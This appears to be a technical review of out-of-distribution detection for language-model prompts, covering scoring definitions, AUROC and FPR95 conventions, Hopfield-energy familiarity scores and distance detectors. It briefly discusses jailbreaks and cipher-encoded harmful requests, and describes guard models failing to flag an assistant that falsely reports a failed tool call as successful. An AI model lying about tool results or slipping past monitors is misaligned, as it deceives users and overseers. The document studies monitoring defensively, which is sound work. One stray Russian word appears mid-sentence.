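# Familiarity and prediction-error signals for detecting out-of-distribution inputs to language models

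## What the detector is asked to decide

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means telling whether an input to a machine-learning system comes from the same source as the examples that define normal input. For a language model, the inputs are prompts, which can be questions, instructions, documents to summarise or whole conversations. A detector gives each prompt a number, and the system's operator picks a cutoff. Prompts on the wrong side of the cutoff are treated differently; for example, the system might decline to answer them or pass them to a human reviewer.

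The older reason for wanting such a detector is reliability. Models tend to answer confidently even when an input is unlike anything in their training data, and the answers are often bad. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from earlier research in which a model trained to summarise BBC articles often output "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary when given CNN articles. The newer reason is safety. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse, and many jailbreaks look strange, with elaborate role-play or encoded text. If strangeness reliably came with danger, a detector built only from normal prompts could stop attacks that nobody has catalogued yet, but that link is far from certain.

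### Tokens, layers and representations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them based on other tokens in the text. The vectors at any layer are the model's representations of the tokens. Texts with similar content tend to have nearby vectors, so the distance between vectors can roughly measure how similar two texts are. After the last layer, a model that writes text converts the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

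A detector can use two kinds of data, the vectors and the next-token probabilities. A 50-token prompt yields 50 vectors at every layer, so the detector must first condense them. The common shortcut is to average them. Another is to use a separate encoder, a model built only to turn a text into one vector. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses three encoders side by side. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) instead follows how the representations change from layer to layer and condenses each prompt's path into nine numbers. These choices matter because two prompts can be close together in one representation and far apart in another.

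### A probability nobody can compute

Hofmann and colleagues give the standard formal definition. Write p_ID(x) for the probability of an input x under the distribution that produced the normal examples. Then x is OOD when

p_ID(x) < ε

for some small threshold ε. Nobody can apply this directly, because nobody knows p_ID. All anyone has is a reference set, a finite pile of examples from it. A detector therefore swaps the unknown probability for a score s, which it computes from a representation φ(x). It labels x in-distribution (ID) if s(φ(x)) is at least some cutoff γ, and OOD if the score is lower. Hofmann and colleagues point out how little s has to get right: it need not behave like a probability at all, so long as it ranks inputs in the order of their probabilities. Their score is high for familiar inputs. Many papers flip the sign and use an anomaly score, which is high for OOD inputs.

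Even that ranking is not entirely natural for text. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so it shrinks with nearly every added token. At a typical probability of one in ten per token, a 100-token prompt has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and a 200-token prompt has probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Read literally, the definition makes almost every long prompt OOD. Practical scores address this by averaging over tokens or using a vector of fixed size, though Saghir found that length still affects some of them.

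Rarity among normal inputs is only half of what matters, because the best score also depends on how common an input is among OOD inputs. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) treats detection as sorting inputs from two sources, with densities p_id for normal inputs and p_ood for OOD inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score catches more OOD inputs at the same rate of false alarms than the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x).

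Ranking prompts by p_id alone can disagree with the definition. Suppose prompt A has a density of 0.001 under both sources, while prompt B has 0.002 under the normal source and 0.02 under the other. By p_id alone, A is more suspicious, since it is half as probable as B among normal inputs. By the ratio, B is more suspicious, since its ratio is 10 and A's is 1. The two rules are sure to agree if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the whole space. Anyone who builds a detector from normal examples alone and ranks inputs by rarity is in effect assuming something like that even spread, which seems a poor assumption when an adversary chooses the prompts.

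In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of detectors that rely on a classifier trained on ID data. Some of these detectors treat high uncertainty as a sign that the input is OOD, and others use a large distance in the classifier's feature space. Li and colleagues argue that neither property is the same as being OOD, and that the mismatch causes errors that larger models and more data do not fix. In summarisation, for example, an ordinary news article has many equally good summaries, so a model can be quite unsure which word should come next even when the article is exactly the sort it trained on.

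### Three meanings of "unseen"

A system can reasonably be said to have "seen" an input in different senses, and each sense needs its own reference set. Suppose a customer pastes a Shakespeare sonnet into a bank's support chat. The sonnet is almost certainly in the model's pretraining text, the huge collection from which it first learned to predict tokens. It is probably not among the examples that taught the model, or whatever monitors the model, which requests are unsafe. It is also nothing like the bank's usual traffic.

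For pretraining, the reference set would have to be the pretraining text, which companies often don't release and which is so broad that it is hard to find anything clearly outside it. Hofmann and colleagues list both difficulties among the obstacles to using their method on large language models. They add that these models are trained in several phases, so it is ambiguous which distribution p_ID refers to.

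Safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs. It includes the examples that teach the model itself to refuse and the labelled examples used to train guard models, which are classifiers that judge whether a prompt or conversation is unsafe. A guard model can fail badly on a kind of misbehaviour that its labelled examples do not cover. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case. In the training data, the assistant's calls to outside software always succeed, and the conversations are labelled "safe". At test time, a call fails, the assistant tells the user that it worked, and the guard model does not flag the lie.

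To study this systematically, they needed kinds of failure that a guard model had demonstrably never seen, and off-the-shelf guard models have seen too many. So they trained their own on 85,164 labelled conversations that leave out seven kinds of failure, and tested them on those seven. They concede that the test material is not new relative to pretraining, but argue that models learn what counts as benign or malign mostly in the later phases of training. This seems roughly right, and it fits their finding that the guard models often fail on the held-out sets, where what they had learned in pretraining was evidently not enough.

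The bank would care most about its own traffic. Saghir explicitly uses "OOD" in this sense, to mean different from the deployment reference, whether or not the pretraining data contained it. An operator can collect such a reference set from its own logs. The set can be small (Saghir uses 200 to 250 examples per task), but it will become outdated as customers' habits change. Ganguly and colleagues instead use about 40,000 prompts from three public collections of instructions, and they include only safe prompts. Their set represents the traffic an operator would like to receive, which may differ from its actual traffic.

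The sonnet is OOD for the bank but well within the underlying model's distribution, so a report that a detector "finds OOD prompts" means little unless the reader knows the reference set.

### Familiarity and prediction error

Two kinds of signal, familiarity and prediction error, stand in for the unknown probability, and both have precursors in psychology. Familiarity comes from research on recognition memory, where a person can be sure of having met someone yet recall no details about them. *Visual novelty, curiosity, and intrinsic reward in machine learning and the brain* (Jaegle, Mehrpour and Rust, 2019) reviews evidence that people can view as many as 10,000 photographs without their memory for them levelling off, and that the brain's novelty signal is graded, like a score. *Amount, not strength of recollection, drives hippocampal activity* sets out one account in which the feeling of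 familiarity arises from a global match between the stimulus and stored representations. A familiarity score for prompts makes a similar comparison, but matches the prompt against the reference set instead of memory.

Prediction error has a counterpart in research on the orienting response, the involuntary turn of attention towards something new. In the physiologist Sokolov's theory, as Zimmer and Richter (2022) summarise it in *Novelty detection and orienting*, the nervous system builds a model of a repeated stimulus and the response fades. A mismatch with the model brings the response back, and a bigger mismatch brings back more of it. For a language model, the simplest equivalent is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) argue in *Novelty or Surprise?* that novelty and surprise should be kept separate,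 because detecting novelty requires checking memory, while surprise requires only an expectation. In an example from Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, a kitchen without its fridge is novel but not surprising if you knew the fridge was going away for repair. Zimmer and Richter add that people also orient to significant stimuli. Neither familiarity nor surprisal measures significance.

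### AUROC

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ID input.

Suppose three ID prompts have anomaly scores of 1, 2 and 3, and two OOD prompts have scores of 2.5 and 4. There are six ways to pair an OOD prompt with an ID prompt. The OOD prompt at 4 scores higher than all three ID prompts, and the one at 2.5 scores higher than those at 1 and 2 but not the one at 3. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a correctly ordered pair.

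Scores that carry no information give an AUROC of 0.5, and scores that tend to rank inputs backwards give less. On a collection of tweets, Saghir measured an AUROC of 0.444 for a distance score, which means that the hateful tweets tended to lie closer to the ordinary reference tweets than other ordinary tweets did. Reversing such a score would raise its AUROC above 0.5, but one needs labelled examples of both kinds to learn that it needs reversing. As Saghir points out, the method then no longer works from normal examples alone.

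AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all five scores in the example would not change it. It also does not depend on how common OOD inputs are. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) lists this as a desirable property. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), an early statement of the detection task, instead warns that AUROC is not ideal when one class is far more common than the other. The warning is more relevant to a public chat service. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate raises about a hundred false alarms for every attack, however good its AUROC.

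### FPR95 and its two conventions

AUROC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, but a working system has to use one. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95 percent true positive rate, is meant to evaluate the detector at a single realistic threshold. The threshold is set so that the detector gets 95 percent of one class right, and FPR95 is the error rate on the other class. Papers differ on which class they treat as positive.

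Hofmann and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 percent of ID inputs, then count the OOD inputs it also accepts. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) had already used this convention. Ganguly and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector catches 95 percent of harmful prompts, then count the safe prompts it also flags. Both groups call the result a false positive rate, and lower is better under both conventions, so a reader can't tell from a table of results which one was used.

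The two can come out far apart on the same detector. Here are invented scores for 100 ID and 100 OOD prompts:

| Anomaly score | ID prompts | OOD prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 5 |
| 2 | 35 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 80 |

If the operator flags only the prompts that score 3, 95 ID prompts and 20 OOD prompts pass, so the FPR95 is 20 percent under Hofmann and colleagues' convention. To catch 95 OOD prompts, the operator has to flag every prompt that scores 2 or 3, which means also flagging 40 ID prompts. The FPR95 is therefore 40 percent under Ganguly and colleagues' convention.

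Hofmann and colleagues report an average of 4.67 percent for their method on a news-summarisation task, which is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the method missed. Ganguly and colleagues report 2.0 percent on OffensEval, a benchmark of offensive language, which is the share of safe prompts that their detector would have stopped. These figures measure different kinds of error, so they can't be compared.

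The conventions also differ in the data an operator needs to set a threshold. An operator can set a threshold that accepts 95 percent of normal traffic using normal traffic alone, but needs a sample of harmful prompts to set one that catches 95 percent of them. The второй threshold holds for future attacks only as far as they resemble that sample. Ganguly and colleagues use this second convention, which is the more natural one for safety, but its catch rate is harder to establish for attacks that nobody has seen.

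### Unfamiliar is one thing, harmful another

In safety research, the OOD half of the test is often a collection of harmful prompts, so it is easy to confuse "improbable under the reference distribution" with "dangerous". Ganguly and colleagues, for example, call adversarial prompts OOD "by definition" because such prompts must deviate from natural language. But the definition uses only a probability and a threshold, not harm, so whether harmful prompts are improbable is an empirical question. A string of gibberish that an automated search has found to confuse the model is presumably improbable, but this is much less clear for a harmful request in plain English. Restricting the reference set to safe prompts does not settle the question, since a harmful request can share its form and most of its words with safe ones.

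Feng and colleagues pair a guard model, which checks whether an input is safe, with an OOD detector, which checks whether it is familiar, and flag the input if it fails either check. They accept that some anomalies are harmless, and they include a test set of 500 harmless conversations in machine-translated Swahili to count the resulting false alarms. Developers can address such false alarms by adding the harmless inputs to the training data, so that they are no longer OOD. The same approach doesn't work for harmful requests with a familiar form, because collecting more normal examples of that form tends to make the requests look even more familiar.

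For an English-language household assistant, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | "How do I make pancakes?" | "How do I read my wife's messages without her knowing?" |
| **Unfamiliar** | The pancake question in Swahili | The question about the messages in a home-made cipher, with instructions to decode it and answer |

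## Scoring familiarity with the energy of an associative memory

An associative memory is a network that stores a set of patterns and, given a damaged or partial copy of one, retrieves the whole. John Hopfield published the best-known design in 1982. Every input to his network has an energy, a single number that is usually lower for stored patterns than for others. Hopfield used the energy to explain how the network retrieves patterns, but it can also serve as a familiarity score. An operator can store the reference set in the memory and treat a high energy as a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

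### The 1982 network

The network has d neurons, each of which takes the value +1 or −1, and a pattern is a list of d such values. Bogacz, Brown and Giraud-Carrier (2001), in *Model of Familiarity Discrimination in the Perirhinal Cortex*, set out the two formulas that define it. The first gives the strength of the connection between neurons i and j, where the sum runs over the stored patterns m:

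w_ij = (1/d) Σ_m m_i m_j, with w_ii = 0

Two neurons that agree in most of the stored patterns get a positive connection, and two that mostly disagree get a negative one. The second formula gives the energy of any state x of the network:

E(x) = −½ Σ_i Σ_j w_ij x_i x_j

A pair of neurons lowers the energy when the two values agree or disagree in the way that was usual among the stored patterns.

To recall a memory, the network starts from the input and updates one neuron at a time. Each neuron adds up the values of the others, weighted by its connections to them, and sets its own value to the sign of the total. No update raises the energy, so the network settles into a state where changing any single neuron would not lower the energy further.

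Suppose a network of four neurons stores the single pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which has energy −1.5. If the last value flips to +1, the energy rises to 0. When the last neuron updates, the weighted sum of its inputs is −0.75, so it switches back to −1, restoring the pattern.

Multiplying out the two formulas shows what the energy measures. With N stored patterns,

E(x) = N/2 − (1/2d) Σ_m (m·x)²

where m·x is the dot product, which here equals the number of positions where the two lists match minus the number where they differ. So the energy is a constant minus a sum of squared similarities. Because of the squares, a pattern and its exact inverse have the same energy, as Bogacz and colleagues point out. It also means that many weak matches can lower the energy as much as one strong match.

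### Recognition needs less than recall

Bogacz and colleagues wanted to explain how the perirhinal cortex, a small region of the temporal lobe, can tell familiar objects from new ones so quickly and for so many objects. They started from the idea that a network can recognize a pattern by checking its energy once, when the pattern is presented, without descending to a stored memory.

The gain in capacity is large, and the argument for it is short. Suppose the stored patterns are random. For a stored pattern, twice the energy is about −d, plus noise from its accidental resemblance to all the other stored patterns. For a new random pattern, it is about 0, plus the same sort of noise. The noise is roughly normal with a standard deviation of √(2N). Put the cutoff halfway, at −d/2. The error rate is then 1 percent when d/2 is 2.33 standard deviations, which gives

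N ≈ 0.023 d²

Recall breaks down at about 0.145 d patterns in a network of d neurons. A network of 1,000 neurons can recall about 145 patterns but recognise about 23,000, and it can still recognise patterns when it stores too many to retrieve any. *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory* (2007) gives the intuition that recognition needs only one bit per pattern, familiar or not, while recall needs the entire pattern.

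A brain could not compute the energy directly, so Bogacz and colleagues built a more realistic network that does a similar calculation with about half the capacity. They estimated that a human perirhinal cortex working this way could recognise around 100 million patterns, with an error rate of one in a million. They put the recall capacity of CA3, a part of the hippocampus that researchers have modelled as an associative memory, at around 100,000 patterns. These are theoretical estimates based on neuron counts.

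The calculation depends heavily on the stored patterns being unrelated, and real inputs seldom are. Messages to a bank's support chat, for example, have much in common because most are polite requests about an account. In *Comparison of Computational Models of Familiarity Discrimination in the Perirhinal Cortex*, Bogacz and Brown (2003) compared networks that strengthen the connections from active inputs, as Hopfield's rule does, with networks that weaken them. When inputs were correlated, the networks that weaken connections could recognise up to thousands of times more stimuli. Hopfield's rule probably does worse because the energy depends on a sum of squared similarities to the stored patterns. If those patterns all share some features, a new input with those features is somewhat similar to every one of them, and the similarities add up.

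The same effect can make a particular new pattern seem familiar. Bogacz and colleagues generated a random pattern of 50 values, then stored 15 others that each shared a different set of 10 values with it. The network classified the original pattern as familiar in 62.4 percent of 1,000 runs, even though it had never stored it. The energy formula gives a similar result. If the other 40 values match only by chance, the 15 squared similarities add up to about 2,100 on average, just over the halfway cutoff of 2,000. People make similar mistakes. After hearing a list such as "sugar", "sour" and "chocolate", they often claim to have heard "sweet", which was not on the list.

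Recognising a pattern seen before is different from judging whether a pattern is typical. Bogacz and colleagues designed their network to recognise patterns it has seen, and they contrast it with industrial systems that look for untypical behaviour in machines. A prompt detector is closer to the industrial systems, because customers rarely send exactly the same message twice. It has to treat a new message as familiar if it resembles the stored ones, and being able to store many exact patterns doesn't help much with that.

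### The modern energy, term by term

Later versions of the network replace the square with a steeper function, so one close match counts for much more than several weak ones. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) trace these versions in *Adaptive Hopfield Network*. Krotov and Hopfield used higher powers in 2016, and Demircigil and colleagues used an exponential in 2017. These changes raised the number of random patterns a network can recall from roughly proportional to d to exponential in d. In 2021, Ramsauer and colleagues extended the idea from lists of +1 and −1 to vectors of real numbers, the form a language model's representations take.

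Alswaidan and Varner (2026), in *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy*, write the resulting energy in full. In the notation used above, it is

E(x) = −(1/β) log Σ_m exp(β m·x) + ½‖x‖² + (1/β) log N + ½M²

The first term is the main measure of familiarity. It takes the dot product of the input with each stored pattern, multiplies each product by a positive number β, exponentiates the results, adds them up and takes the logarithm. This log-sum-exp is a soft version of the maximum, so it is high if the input is very similar to at least one stored pattern. The term has a minus sign, so high similarity gives low energy.

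The second term is half the squared length of the input. Without it, an input that points in roughly the right direction could get an arbitrarily low energy just by being long. The last two terms depend only on the memory, and M is the length of its longest pattern. These terms don't affect how one memory ranks different inputs, but they keep the energy from going negative and matter when comparing energies from memories of different sizes.

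If all the stored patterns have the same length, the formula simplifies to

E(x) = −(1/β) log [ (1/N) Σ_m exp(−(β/2)‖x − m‖²) ]

Up to a constant factor, the expression in brackets is a probability density, the average of Gaussians with variance 1/β centered on the stored patterns. The energy therefore ranks inputs by an estimate of p_ID, the unknown probability in the formal definition of OOD. The estimate is good to the extent that normal inputs scatter evenly around the reference examples.

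A modern memory also lacks the compression that made the older capacity results interesting. The 1982 network stores all its patterns in one d-by-d table of connections, whereas computing the modern energy requires the patterns themselves. A larger reference set does not overload the memory, but it requires more storage and more dot products per input.

### What the inverse temperature does

β is called the inverse temperature, as in physics. When β is very large, only the most similar stored pattern affects the energy. If the patterns have equal length, the energy becomes half the squared distance to the nearest one. When β is very small, all the patterns count equally, and the energy becomes half the squared distance to their average, plus a constant.

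Suppose the bank's memory holds two patterns, (1, 0) for questions about cards and (0, 1) for questions about mortgages. An input at (0.8, 0.6) has similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to the two patterns. With β = 10, the log-sum-exp is (1/10) log(e⁸ + e⁶), or about 0.81. Half the squared length is 0.5, so the energy without the constants is about −0.31. An input at (−0.6, −0.8) points away from both patterns. Its log-sum-exp is about −0.59, so its energy is about 1.09.

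Here are those two inputs, along with one of the stored patterns and the point exactly halfway between the patterns, with the constants again left out:

| Input | Energy at β = 10 | Energy at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a stored pattern | −0.500 | −0.813 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | −0.313 | −0.898 |
| (0.707, 0.707), halfway between the patterns | −0.276 | −0.900 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | 1.087 | 0.502 |

The gap between (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8) is 1.4 in both columns, so in this example β doesn't affect how well the score detects an input unlike anything stored. However, the order of the other three rows reverses. At β = 10 the stored pattern is the most familiar input, as it should be. At β = 1 it is less familiar than the halfway point, which was not stored. A low β therefore gives higher familiarity scores to inputs that blend several ordinary kinds of request, even if no normal user ever combines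 them.

A suitable β depends on the vectors' scale and their number of dimensions, d. Doubling the length of every vector quadruples the dot products, which has the same effect on the exponentials as quadrupling β. For random patterns of length 1, Alswaidan and Varner calculate that the memory switches from averaging patterns to picking out single ones when β is around √d. In their simulation with 64 dimensions and 16 patterns, the switch happened at a β of roughly 5 to 10. Representations of real text are far from random, so √d is at best a starting point.

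### The link to attention

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, uses attention to adjust each token's vector based on the others. Attention compares a query vector with a set of key vectors, turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of a set of value vectors.

Alswaidan and Varner, following Ramsauer and colleagues, explain that attention performs the same calculation as one step of descent on the modern Hopfield energy. The gradient of the energy at x is x minus a weighted average of the stored patterns, with the same weights that attention would use, so one full step from x gives that average. The match is exact if the stored patterns serve as both keys and values and β is 1/√d. It is looser in practice because attention layers use different vectors for keys and values.

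Attention in a language model discards information about how familiar each input is. It divides by the sum of the exponentials to make its weights add up to 1, and the logarithm of that sum is the main term of the energy.

For the bank input (0.8, 0.6) with β = 10, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so one step leads to (0.88, 0.12). The other bank input, (−0.6, −0.8), has much lower similarities, but the difference between them is again 0.2, so the weights are the same and one step also leads to (0.88, 0.12). Because the familiar and unfamiliar inputs can't be told apart after one step, a detector has to measure the energy before the network starts moving towards a memory.

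### Storing the training set and comparing

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on In-Distribution Data Patterns Memorization with Modern Hopfield Energy*, used the energy to detect out-of-distribution inputs to classifiers. Their "store-then-compare" method works on a trained classifier without further training. It runs the training examples through the classifier and stores the vectors from the second-to-last layer. For a new input, the classifier predicts a class, and the detector computes the log-sum-exp of the input's similarities to the stored vectors for that class.

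The simplified version keeps only one pattern per class, the average of that class's training vectors. The score is then the similarity between the input and that average. The log-sum-exp reduces to this score, up to a constant, when β is small, but the simplified version has no β to choose.

Both versions drop the squared-length term, which can reverse how a vector's length affects its familiarity. At β = 10, doubling (0.8, 0.6) to (1.6, 1.2) raises the full energy from about −0.31 to 0.40, so the longer input counts as less familiar. Without the squared-length term, the same doubling lowers the score from −0.81 to −1.60, so it counts as more familiar. Dropping the term could help if a classifier produces longer vectors for inputs it recognises, but an operator would need to check whether that holds for a different model.

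### The other "energy score"

Many papers on OOD detection use "energy" for a different quantity, which Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed as a detector in 2020. It uses the logits, the raw scores that a classifier gives to its classes before converting them into probabilities. In its simplest form, with f_k(x) for the logit of class k,

E_logit(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

The formula for the logit energy looks much like the first term of the Hopfield energy, but it sums over the model's possible outputs, which for a language model are the tokens in its vocabulary, instead of over reference examples. An operator can store different prompts to change which inputs count as familiar under the Hopfield energy. The logit energy has no reference set to change, so a bank and a hospital that use the same model would get the same logit energy for the same text, even though their normal traffic is quite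 different.

The logit energy also depends on the overall level of the logits, which doesn't affect the model's probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 produce exactly the same probabilities as logits of 5, 4 and 3, but the energies are −2.41 and −5.41. Standard training of a language model optimizes the probabilities, so it doesn't directly constrain this level. The level may still carry information about familiarity, but this needs to be tested for each model.

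### Giving unknown inputs somewhere to go

Moriai, Inoue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rectified Lagrangian for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Modern Hopfield Networks* that a standard modern Hopfield network cannot reject an input, because its dynamics carry any input, however strange, to some stored memory. In their tests with images, OOD inputs started with higher energies than normal ones, but after four steps of descent the two groups were almost impossible to tell apart.

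Their remedy adds a resting place for unknown inputs at the origin, the vector whose entries are all zero. At each step, the network checks whether the sum of the exponentials Σ_m exp(β m·x) reaches a constant γ. If it does, the usual update goes ahead, and if it doesn't, the state moves to the origin. (The name comes from the Lagrangian, a function from which the network's dynamics follow. The change consists of replacing its negative values with zero.)

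In the bank example with β = 10 and γ = 10, the sum is about 3,384 for (0.8, 0.6), so that input moves to a memory as before. The sum is about 0.003 for (−0.6, −0.8), so that input goes to the origin. Every dot product with the zero vector is 0, so each of the two stored patterns adds 1 to the sum there. The input stays at the origin because the total of 2 is below γ. The method therefore needs γ to be larger than the number of patterns. A higher γ sends more inputs to the origin, so γ works as the detector's threshold.

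Moriai and colleagues also learn the patterns from normal data instead of copying them from examples, so that inputs with a low estimated probability are the ones that end up at the origin. They tested the method on three image classifiers, using small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection (ten classes) or CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) as normal inputs and nine other image collections as OOD inputs. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent, with the threshold set to accept 95 percent of normal images:

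| Detector | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 34.19 | 37.74 | 38.65 | 77.07 |
| Logit energy | 15.25 | 14.81 | 16.79 | 70.67 |
| Zhang and colleagues, all patterns | 7.41 | 6.41 | 9.70 | 35.70 |
| Zhang and colleagues, class averages | 7.41 | 6.43 | 10.00 | 35.61 |
| Rectified Lagrangian | 5.85 | 5.14 | 7.47 | 35.29 |

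Comparing inputs with stored examples beats the logit energy here, with about half as many misses in every column. The rectified Lagrangian adds a smaller improvement on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it leads by 0.32 points, but its results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.93, so the lead is too small to count as an improvement.

The new resting place is also unlikely to explain the improvement. Moriai and colleagues ran this benchmark without simulating the dynamics, so their detector thresholds a log-sum-exp, much as Zhang and colleagues' does, but over learned patterns. The learned patterns are therefore the more likely source of the gain. The resting place would matter if one network had to both retrieve memories and reject strange inputs.

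In the same table, storing every training vector did no better than storing one average per class, which suggests that each class forms a single compact cluster. Every method also did much worse with a hundred classes than with ten, which Moriai and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of the normal images. Prompts to a general-purpose assistant are even more varied, so these methods may have the same problem with them.

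### Training with outliers near the boundary

The detectors so far use only normal data and leave the classifier's representations unchanged. In *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hofmann, Schmid and colleagues (2024) change those representations by training the classifier using auxiliary outliers, a large collection of images that stands in for the unknown OOD inputs. For CIFAR-10, they used downsized images from ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection.

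The model learns little from most auxiliary outliers because they look nothing like the normal images. Hopfield Boosting concentrates on the outliers that are hard to tell apart from normal images. It keeps one memory of normal images and another of outliers, and uses Gaussians centered on the stored patterns to estimate P, the probability that an image is normal. Its boundary energy equals (1/β) log[P(1 − P)], up to a constant, and is highest where P is one half.

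Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw 128 normal images at random, and 128 outliers with a preference for those near the boundary.
2. Adjust the network to classify the normal images correctly and to lower the boundary energy of all 256 images, which moves both kinds away from the boundary.
3. After each pass through the normal data, recompute the boundary energies of 500,000 outliers and update the preferences.

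The chance of drawing an outlier is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is computed from the memories. An outlier with P = 0.5 is therefore drawn about 25 times as often as one with P = 0.01.

To score a new image, the detector computes the log-sum-exp of its similarities to 50,000 normal patterns and subtracts the same quantity for 50,000 outliers. All the vectors have length 1, so the score needs no squared-length term. Under the cloud model, this difference is 1/β times the logarithm of the ratio between two estimated densities. It therefore estimates the ratio that the Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies as the best possible score, assuming the auxiliary outliers resemble the real OOD inputs. With the smaller of the networks tested, scoring added a modest 7.5 percent to the computation needed to process an image.

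Hofmann, Schmid and colleagues compared the method with eight others that also train on outliers. They accept 95 percent of normal images, as Moriai and colleagues do, and report these average FPR95 figures:

| Normal images | Hopfield Boosting | POEM, the previous best |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | 2.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.94 | 11.76 |
| ImageNet-1K | 36.60 | 50.74 |

Results varied across the datasets in these averages. With ImageNet-1K as the normal data, Hopfield Boosting missed 11.11 percent of images from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, while POEM missed 45.37 percent. On pictures of textures, Hopfield Boosting missed 44.59 percent and POEM missed 31.26 percent.

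Most of the benefit seems to come from simply training on outliers. Without the outlier part of the training, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 50.40 percent. Training with randomly chosen outliers reduced it to 2.06 percent. Adding a two-layer network that prepares the vectors for the memory reduced it to 1.46 percent, and then favoring outliers near the boundary reduced it to 0.92 percent.

The 50.40 percent is also a reason to be cautious about the good results of Zhang and colleagues' detector in the earlier table. The two experiments differ in their test images, how they scale the vectors and what they store, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a Hopfield-type score on an ordinary classifier did very well in one experiment and poorly in the other, so these details appear to matter a lot.

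Hofmann, Schmid and colleagues raise doubts about the benchmarks. On two of the six test collections for CIFAR-10, nearly every method had an FPR95 of zero. They suspect that resizing left traces that made the images easy to spot. The hardest collection, Places 365, consists of photographs of scenes. Many of those the detector rated most familiar contained aeroplanes, horses or cars, which are CIFAR-10 classes. These ratings are hard to call mistakes, since the images do contain what the detector was trained to treat as normal.

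### From images to prompts

The evidence for all three detectors comes mainly from images. The closest method for text in this line of work is AP-OOD, which uses attention to combine a text's token vectors into a distance-based score. The Hopfield formula would accept vectors from a language model without change, but several choices that made it work for images have no obvious counterpart for text.

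The first is the use of classes. Zhang and colleagues compare an input only with examples of its predicted class, but prompts don't come with classes. If an operator put all the reference prompts in one memory, the simplified version would compare every prompt with their overall average. In the bank example, that average lies between cards and mortgages, where there may be no normal prompts. Grouping the reference prompts by topic first might solve this, but the operator would have to decide how many topics there are.

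The score also depends on β. Hofmann, Schmid and colleagues tried five values and kept the one with the lowest FPR95 on a separate set of outliers, which was 4 for the CIFAR collections and 32 for ImageNet-1K. An operator who has only normal prompts can't choose β this way, and the example with two stored patterns shows that a poor choice can make an invented mixture score as more familiar than a real example.

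Auxiliary outliers are harder to choose for prompts than for images. Hofmann, Schmid and colleagues stress that the selection is crucial because it determines where the boundary around the normal data lies. If the operator uses random web text, the detector learns to separate bank questions from web text. With known attacks as the outliers, the detector learns to recognise those kinds of attack, and its score no longer measures only unfamiliarity.

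All of these scores also depend on the kind of similarity the vectors encode. Wang and colleagues give the example of "click", which is close to "tap" in meaning, "clique" in sound and "clock" in spelling. A dot product assigns each pair of vectors a single value, so it can't switch between these kinds of similarity. Their network learns a similarity measure from examples of the task, but they tested it on retrieval and classification, not on OOD detection. With an ordinary dot product, a new message might score as familiar against a memory of bank prompts because of its topic, politeness or length, and the energy alone doesn't show which.

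## Scoring familiarity by distance in a model's representations

At the extremes of β, the Hopfield energy reduces to the distance from either the nearest stored example or the average of all stored examples. Each distance also works as a detector by itself, with no β to choose.

### The procedure

An operator builds a distance detector in four steps:

1. Choose a model and a layer to take vectors from.
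2. Run every reference text through the model and condense its token vectors into one vector, usually by averaging them.
3. Summarise the reference vectors with a few statistics, or store them all.
4. Condense each new prompt in the same way and measure its distance from the summary or from the stored vectors.

The vectors can come from the model that will answer the prompt, which computes them anyway, or from a separate encoder. Detection also depends on which part of the model the vectors come from. Hofmann and colleagues tested distances on a model that summarises news, using vectors from either the part that reads the article or the part that writes the summary. With Mahalanobis distance, the detector missed 64 percent of articles from Newsroom, a collection from 38 publications, when it used the reading part and 49 percent when it used the writing part. For casual chat dialogues, it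 missed 0.2 percent with the reading part and 15 percent with the writing part.

### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector z lies from the reference average μ, in units of the reference set's own spread. Its square is

d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

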